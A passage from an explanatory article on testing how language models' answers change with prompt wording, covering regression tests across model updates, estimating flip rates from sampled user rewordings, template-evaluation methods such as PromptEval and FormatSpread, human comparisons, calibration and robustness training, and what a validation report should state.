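The two accuracies show only that there were 20 more gains than losses, and the losses could have been anything from 0 to 180. Here the update broke 50 of the 800 answers that had been correct, or 6.25%. If the questions represent real use, a service with a million requests a month would get about 50,000 of them wrong that the old version would have got right.

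Even the improvement is uncertain. Its standard error is about $\sqrt{120}/1000$, or 1.1 percentage points, so a 95% interval runs from roughly −0.1 to 4.1 points. Some of the 50 losses may also be noise. If rerunning the old version turned 20 of its correct answers wrong, the update probably accounts for only about 30 of the losses.

An update can also improve overall accuracy while making the model worse on one group of questions. Suppose 100 of the questions are about refunds, and the old version got 80 of them right. If 30 of the 50 losses and 5 of the gains are in this group, accuracy on refunds falls from 80% to 55%. Ma and colleagues therefore recommend testing groups of similar questions, because overall accuracy is too coarse and single predictions change too often to count each change as a failed test. In their GitHub data, discussions in which the toxicity was aimed at code made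 up 21.6% of the toxic cases but 33.3% of the regressions. With only 74 toxic discussions, such differences are suggestive at best.

### A regression test for prompts

A team can prepare most of the test before any update arrives.

1. Freeze the questions and wordings. The set should include real requests, cases that failed in the past, and every wording that was a serious candidate. The team also records the model's exact name, the settings and the scoring program. It should keep all this in its own files. OpenAI set 30 November 2026 as the shutdown date for both its stored prompts and its evaluation dashboard.

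2. Run both versions repeatedly, during the same days, so that changes in the provider's software affect both. If a model gets a question right half the time under either version, single runs will show a false regression 25% of the time. With five runs of each, the chance that the old version is right every time and the new one wrong every time is about 0.1%. Smaller declines, such as from five right answers to three, need more runs. For 300 questions and four wordings, five runs of both versions take 12,000 calls. The old version has to run before its shutdown date, and saving its full replies lets the team regrade them later.

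3. Compare the results item by item. It is best to look for format failures first, then sort the real regressions into groups and read them. Software can help with the reading. Dixit, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *RETAIN*, built a tool that shows two models' replies side by side and has a language model describe how they differ. In a trial with 12 people, users identified 165 errors with it and 86 with a spreadsheet. But when the tool had to mark every reply with a given kind of error, it found only 38% of them, so it is better for discovering kinds of regression than for counting them. The team should decide before seeing the results how large a loss it will accept in each group, and which questions must not fail at all.

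4. Rank the wordings again on the new version. The old favourite may have lost its lead, as the detailed description did on `gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct`. If no existing wording is good enough, the team rewrites the prompt and repeats the whole test, because a rule that repairs one group of questions can damage another. Some questions should stay hidden from whoever does the rewriting.

A small part of the test, such as fifty questions, is worth running every week even when the model's name has not changed. Fifty questions are far too few to detect a loss of two points, but they would probably reveal a broken output format.

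## Validating a system when flips cannot be forecast

A regression test covers the questions and wordings that a team already has. Users will write new ones, and nobody can reliably forecast which of them will flip an answer. The team can still estimate how often flips happen, much as a pollster can estimate the result of a vote without knowing how any one person will vote. This requires a random sample of the wordings that users will supply.

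### Sampling the wordings that users will write

The team has to work out which part of the prompt will vary in use. In most products the developer fixes the template, including separators and option labels, while customers vary how they word their questions. A test of 300 formats therefore reveals little about what customers will experience. The population to sample is a group of people in particular circumstances, such as French-speaking customers typing questions into a phone app.

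Logs of real requests are the best source of wordings to test, because they include requests with missing accents and half-finished sentences that testers may not think of. A new product has no logs, but the team can describe a situation to intended users and ask them to write the question themselves, since they might copy the vocabulary of a finished question. Someone then checks that each wording calls for the same answer as the standard one, and the team runs both, several times if answers vary between runs.

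Suppose a tester draws 60 wordings at random, each from a different person and about a different question that the system answers correctly in its standard wording. None of them flips the answer. If the true flip rate is $p$, the chance of such a clean result is $(1-p)^{60}$, which equals 5% when

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/60} \approx 0.049$$

If a tester tries 60 wordings and sees no flips, the tester can state with 95% confidence that the flip rate is below about 4.9%, because a higher rate would have produced at least one flip more than 95% of the time. One flip among the 60 would raise this limit to 7.7%. Lowering the limit to 1% takes 299 wordings without a flip, and lowering it to 0.1% takes 2,995.

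The calculation requires independent draws. If the tester tried six wordings of each of ten questions, and each question flipped under all its wordings or under none, the 60 results would be no more informative than ten, and the limit would be 26%. Real questions are less extreme, but testing many questions in one new wording each is still better than testing a few questions in many wordings.

The 4.9% limit applies to the population average, and the worst wording may still flip the answer every time. If 1% of users write in a way that always causes a flip, 60 random draws will miss all of them 55% of the time. A team that worries about a particular group, such as people writing in a second language, needs a separate sample from it. The limit doesn't cover attackers, because they search for harmful wordings instead of drawing them at random.

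The test on the 60 typed questions also does not cover wordings from outside the population they were drawn from. If the company adds voice input, questions will arrive with fillers and transcription errors, and the test gives no upper bound on how often those will flip an answer.

Many testers would rather have a language model write the 60 wordings. The arithmetic still works if the draws are independent, but the result then applies only to rewordings that this model writes when given this instruction. Romanou and colleagues suspect that such rewordings use more standard language, which would make the test underestimate the flip rate for real users. If the tester asks for all 60 in one request, the model may also produce near-copies, which add little information.

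Rewordings that change the meaning raise the measured flip rate. In *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used a pool of four models to reword questions. One model rewrote each question, two others reviewed the result, and the fourth settled disagreements. People who checked a sample found that 91.7% of the rewrites preserved the answer. If the other 8.3% were included in a test, they could account for all of a measured flip rate of 5%. Using several models makes the wordings less dependent on one model's style, but it doesn't make them typical of users.

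### Many templates on a small budget

Some teams do have to cover many templates, for instance because their customers write their own. Testing 100 templates on 1,000 questions takes 100,000 calls. Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, developed PromptEval, a method that estimates the accuracy of every template from a small share of these calls. It uses a model from educational testing, in which a pupil's chance of solving an exercise depends on the pupil's ability and the exercise's difficulty. Templates take the place of pupils:

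$$P(Y_{ij} = 1) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \beta_j)}}$$

Here $Y_{ij}$ is 1 if the language model answers question $j$ correctly under template $i$, $\theta_i$ measures how well the template works, and $\beta_j$ is the difficulty of the question. The method has four steps:

1. Choose which pairs to test. The program repeatedly takes a template with the fewest tests so far and pairs it with one of the least-tested questions that it has not yet met.
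2. Fit $\theta$ and $\beta$ to the results by logistic regression.
3. Estimate each template's accuracy as $\lambda_i A_i + (1-\lambda_i) B_i$, where $\lambda_i$ is the share of questions tested with it, $A_i$ its accuracy on those questions, and $B_i$ its average predicted probability of a correct answer on the rest.
4. Sort the estimates and read off the quantiles. Polo and colleagues suggest the 5% quantile, which about 95% of the templates exceed, as a measure of what users get if they have no experience in writing prompts.

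On MMLU, Polo and colleagues report accurate quantiles across 100 templates using only as many model calls as two ordinary runs with a single template. In the example above, that would be 2,000 calls, or 20 per template. At an accuracy of 70%, the share of correct answers among 20 questions has a standard error of about 10 percentage points, so raw scores would differ widely even among equally good templates. PromptEval can reduce this error by computing $\theta_i$ from features of the template, such as an embedding, so that results from one template also inform the estimates for similar ones. Polo and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, the estimated distribution approaches the true one as the numbers of templates and questions grow. For a test of limited size, a team can check the error by running a few templates on all the questions.

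PromptEval estimates how accuracy varies between templates, but it can't identify which answers will flip. Flips depend largely on how a particular question interacts with a particular template, and PromptEval's formula has no term for that interaction.

To find the extremes, Sclar and colleagues built a search program called FormatSpread. For each format it keeps a probability distribution over the accuracy that the format might have. After $S_i$ correct answers to $N_i$ questions, this is a Beta distribution with parameters $\alpha_i + S_i$ and $\beta_i + N_i - S_i$, where $\alpha_i$ and $\beta_i$ (not the difficulties above) express what the tester assumed beforehand. The program then uses Thompson sampling:

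1. Draw one random accuracy for every format from its distribution.
2. Test the format with the highest draw on a small batch of new questions, and update its distribution.
3. Repeat until half the budget is gone.
4. Spend the other half in the same way on the format with the lowest draw, keeping all earlier results.

A format with few tests has a wide distribution, so its draw is sometimes extreme, and it then gets another batch of questions. This rarely happens to a format that is clearly average, so most of the calls go to the candidates for best and worst. With GPT-3.5, a search over 320 formats cost less than $10 per task on average.

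Spreading the calls evenly would give a much less accurate result. With 32,000 calls, each of the 320 formats would get 100 questions, and at a true accuracy of 70%, each estimate would have a standard error of 4.6 points. If these errors were independent, the best and worst of 320 equally good formats would appear to be about 27 points apart. Thompson sampling shrinks this false spread by further testing the formats that seem best and worst. It can also underestimate the spread, because the worst format may do well on its first batch by luck and get no further tests.

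The search covers only the formats it starts with. Even if it ranked all 320 perfectly, another format drawn at random from the same grammar would have a 1 in 321 chance of doing worse than all of them, and nobody could tell how much worse.

Both methods need templates that fit every question. Users' rewordings are specific to their own questions, so a team that wants to know about those still has to take a random sample.

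### How people respond to reworded instructions

A certifier also has to decide what flip rate is acceptable. When a system takes over human work, a natural standard is the flip rate of people doing the same work, since they may also answer differently when their instructions change.

In *Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?*, Li, Papay and Klinger (2025) gave people and five open models the same modified instructions. The models rated or sorted texts for offensiveness, politeness, irony and emotion, and answered 100 times for every combination of text and instructions. People did only the offensiveness and emotion tasks, each with ten versions of the instructions. Ten people labelled each text under each version, and nobody saw more than one version of the same task. The researchers compared the distribution of answers under each new version with the distribution under the basic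 version, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence. This is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence of the two distributions from their mean, and is 0 when the two are identical.

New sets of labels, such as a finer scale or synonyms of the old labels, shifted both people's and models' answers. Typing errors and reversing the order of the labels affected people's answers less than the models'.

The resemblance between people and models should give a certifier little reassurance, because a finer scale changes the task, and anyone who follows the instructions may have to answer differently. People did better than models on the changes that should not affect the answer.

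Two features of the design affect this comparison in opposite directions. Ten people give a noisier estimate than 100 model answers, which makes people look more sensitive than they are. If two labels are equally popular for a text, the share choosing one of them typically differs by about 22 percentage points between two groups of ten people, but by only 7 between two sets of 100 answers. The choice of modified versions makes the models look worse, because Li and colleagues picked six of the nine based on how far each had moved the models' answers, and included the most extreme cases.

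Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, made a similar comparison for LLM judges. Claude 3 Opus wrote four rewordings of each judge's instructions, and five models applied all five versions at a temperature close to zero. Ten annotators worked with the same instructions on 650 items, with at least three people per item. The main measure of agreement was Fleiss' kappa:

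$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

where $P_o$ is the share of pairs of verdicts that agree and $P_e$ is the share expected by chance. People reached 0.80. The models reached 0.89 when they reran an unchanged prompt, but their agreement across the five wordings averaged only 0.40 in the paper's table (the text gives 0.24). It was lowest, at 0.26, for the overall quality of a reply in a dialogue, and highest, at 0.69, for whether an answer follows from the evidence supplied. On that last task Kimi K2.5 reached 0.90, so some judges do meet the human standard on some tasks.

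The level of agreement among the human annotators is uncertain. Their Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.63, although alpha is usually close to Fleiss' kappa. Kappa can also make small disagreements look large when nearly all verdicts are the same. If 95% of verdicts are "yes", two verdicts agree 90.5% of the time by chance, so 94% agreement gives a kappa of only 0.37. This may have happened on the yes-or-no tasks, where kappa averaged between 0.26 and 0.39 but the original instructions gave the same verdict as the majority of the five wordings in 94.7% of cases. On tasks with a rating scale, they matched the majority in only 44% of cases, partly because no rating had a majority in 41% of cases.

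A certifier can give people and the system the same questions in the same wordings and compare how often each flips. Suppose people flip on 4% of wordings, and the certifier wants 95% confidence that the system's rate is lower. A test of 74 wordings without a flip is enough, but it would reject a system with a true rate of 2%, half the human rate, about 78% of the time. With 300 wordings, the certifier can allow six flips and would reject the same system about 39% of the time.

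Matching human performance is not always sufficient, because different people make different mistakes, while a single model may make the same mistake for every user who chooses a certain wording. *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?* (2023) also cautions researchers against assuming how people follow instructions without testing it. The right people to test depend on the task. Crowd workers can set the standard for rating dialogues, but a system that advises on drug doses should be compared with pharmacists or doctors.

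### Methods that reduce sensitivity

If the flip rate is too high, the team can try to lower it. In *When Punctuation Matters*, Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2025) compared four methods for doing this on eight open models with up to 9 billion parameters. They used 52 classification and multiple-choice tasks and measured the spread over ten formats.

The most successful method was batch calibration, which corrects a model's general preference for certain labels. For each label $y$, it subtracts the average log probability over a batch of $B$ questions before choosing:

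$$\hat{y}_i = \arg\max_y \left[\log p(y \mid x_i) - \frac{1}{B}\sum_{k=1}^{B} \log p(y \mid x_k)\right]$$

Batch calibration subtracts each label's average score across a batch of questions from its score on each question. If a colon in the template makes the model favour "yes" on every question, the average for "yes" rises too, and the subtraction cancels the effect. The method significantly reduced the spread in six of the eight models and raised the accuracy of all eight. But it assumes that the labels are about equally common. When Seleznyov and colleagues made one label the right answer in 90% of cases, batch calibration's average rank among five approaches, including the plain prompt, worsened from 2.6 to 3.2, behind the plain prompt at 2.7. Medical screening has this kind of imbalance, since most results are negative.

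The other methods did less to reduce the spread:

- Averaging the label probabilities over several formats reduced it in four models, but a single bad format could lower the accuracy.
- Further training on examples in varied formats raised accuracy more than any other method, yet reduced the spread in only one model.
- Penalising answers that change when random tokens change ranked last for the quality of its answers.

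Batch calibration needs label probabilities. For models that don't provide them, Seleznyov and colleagues took a vote among the answers from several formats. On ten tasks, voting reduced the average spread from 4.5 to 2.8 points for DeepSeek V3 and from 3.2 to 1.8 for GPT-4.1, with almost no change in accuracy. The two small open models they tested on the same tasks had spreads of 16 and 19 points without voting.

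Taking a majority vote across several wordings of a question makes a model's answers more consistent, which raises accuracy on questions it usually gets right and lowers accuracy on questions it usually gets wrong. If a model answers a question correctly under 90% of wordings, the majority answer from five independent wordings is correct 99% of the time. If it answers correctly under only 40%, the majority answer is correct 32% of the time.

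Subasic and colleagues averaged LLM judges' scores over five wordings of the instructions. Compared with using the original wording alone, this raised the correlation with human ratings on three datasets, from 0.42 to 0.54, 0.47 to 0.55, and 0.49 to 0.54. Correlations reached up to 0.63 when they used only the items on which more than half of the wordings agreed, but that leaves out the difficult items. They acknowledge that five runs of one wording might have helped as well.

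Using five wordings also takes five times as many calls as using one. To save calls, Subasic and colleagues trained a small classifier to predict from the text whether the first verdict would match the majority. It correctly identified 85% of the first verdicts that differed from the majority and 69% of those that matched it. Using the classifier reduced the average from five calls to about two.

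### Training the model on varied prompts

A team with access to a model's weights can train it to depend less on wording. Liu and colleagues turned multiple-choice questions into true-or-false statements, fill-in-the-blank sentences, and open questions, and trained models on all four types. They counted a question as solved in a given type if the model answered at least two of three paraphrases correctly. The last column shows how many of the questions solved in at least one type were solved in all four.

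| Model and training | Solved in at least one type | Solved in all four | Share of solvable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM4 9B, no further training | 76.7% | 12.1% | 15.8% |
| GLM4 9B, more multiple-choice questions only | 81.6% | 12.1% | 14.8% |
| GLM4 9B, 30% of questions in all four types | 90.2% | 17.8% | 19.7% |
| GLM4 9B, every question in all four types | 92.2% | 19.6% | 21.3% |
| GLM4 32B, no further training | 89.9% | 26.0% | 28.9% |
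| GLM4 32B, every question in all four types | 93.3% | 31.1% | 33.3% |

(In the row with 30%, the researchers chose the questions on which the untrained model's results differed most between types.)

The improvement came from the variety of question types, because more multiple-choice training did not increase the share of questions solved in all four types. Expanding fewer than a third of the questions produced much of the benefit. The trained 9B model still failed in at least one type on 79% of the questions it could solve, and the larger model did better without any training.

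Not all of these failures are flips. An open question is harder than a choice between four options, so a model may recognise the right answer but be unable to produce it. With the true-or-false statements, a model can be right without knowing the answer, since a guess is right half the time.

Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026), in *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, varied the prompt templates while keeping the tasks the same. They trained four models with up to 8 billion parameters on 48 datasets, then tested them on 11 datasets from tasks not included in training. The best simple method used many templates but only one per batch (the examples used for a single update of the model's weights). It raised Llama 3.2 1B's score with the worst template from 0.210 to 0.363 (1 is a perfect match with the reference answer) and Qwen3 0.6B's from 0.308 to 0.449. On Llama 3.1 8B, several multi-template methods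 lowered the worst-template score.

Every method left a performance gap of 40% to 57% between the best and worst templates. Two methods that penalise the model for treating equivalent prompts differently mostly did no better than simply training on varied templates. They made the model more consistent on the training data, but the improvement did not carry over to new tasks.

Sadrieh and Štefánik trace part of the difficulty to conflicting updates. They computed each template's update separately and found that, for 57% to 64% of the weights, at least two templates produced changes in opposite directions. An ordinary update averages these changes, so they partly cancel. In the thesis on prompt-agnostic models, Sadrieh therefore tried an update that changes each weight in the majority direction and ignores the templates with the opposite direction. This nearly halved the variation between templates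 on individual questions with little loss of accuracy, but only in models where training could change all the weights.

Developers can also search for a prompt that tolerates rewording. *Beyond Magic Words* (2026) describes an optimizer that looks for prompts whose paraphrases also perform well, without needing access to the model's weights.

A team that uses any of these methods still needs to test the system on users' wordings. Most of the measured gains concern formats or templates, and adding a vote or training a new model produces a different system from the one the team tested before.

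### A medical example

*When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* shows that a test supports few conclusions if it measures the wrong thing. GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and three medical models answered 100 questions from MedMCQA, a collection of medical exam questions, before and after changes to the questions' words or sentence structure. In one example, a model correctly diagnosed chronic obstructive pulmonary disease in a 72-year-old smoker with a cough, wheezing and a barrel chest, but chose fluid in the lungs after the sentence structure changed.

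The main results in *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* don't show how often this happens. They report a "response rate", which is the share of valid responses, and a valid response can still be wrong. GPT-3.5's rate fell from 99.2% to 96.1% with changed words and to 94.2% with changed structure, and the other models declined by similar amounts. The paper's conclusion still presents the decline as a loss of accuracy, and its abstract warns of incorrect dosages, which the table doesn't measure.

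The sample is also small. If 94 of 100 responses are valid, a 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 87% to 98%. Some of the changes may also alter the meaning. One example replaces "auscultation" (listening to the sounds of the body) with "stethoscope".

A clinic that wanted to certify such a system would collect descriptions of symptoms from its own staff or patients and have clinicians confirm that each rewording describes the same case. It would then count how many correct answers became wrong, and count the dangerous errors separately. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one rewording in 1,000 leads to a dangerous answer, it would need to test 2,995 independent rewordings and find no dangerous answers. Few clinics could collect and check that many. A clinic with a smaller sample can make only a weaker claim, and may have to require that a clinician confirm every answer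 before anyone acts on it.

### What a validation report should state

A reader of the report needs to be able to tell whether the result applies to their own use of the system. The report should therefore state:

- the model's snapshot and settings, the template, any voting or calibration, and the scoring program, including the instructions to an LLM judge;
- whose wordings the test represents, and how the team drew the sample;
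- how many people wrote the wordings, how many questions these cover, who checked their meaning, and how many the checkers rejected;
- how often answers changed when the team reran an unchanged prompt;
- how many correct answers became wrong, with a confidence limit for the whole population and for each group that matters;
- the 5% quantile of accuracy and the worst result found, if the template can vary in use;
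- the flip rate that the team had decided to accept before the test, and the human results behind that decision;
- which users and uses the sample leaves out, and which changes, such as a new snapshot or template, make a new test necessary.

For the example with 60 wordings, the main finding could read: "We tested 60 questions, each reworded by a different French-speaking customer. No rewording changed a correct answer. For typed questions from these customers, the flip rate is below 4.9% with 95% confidence. We did not test dictated questions."
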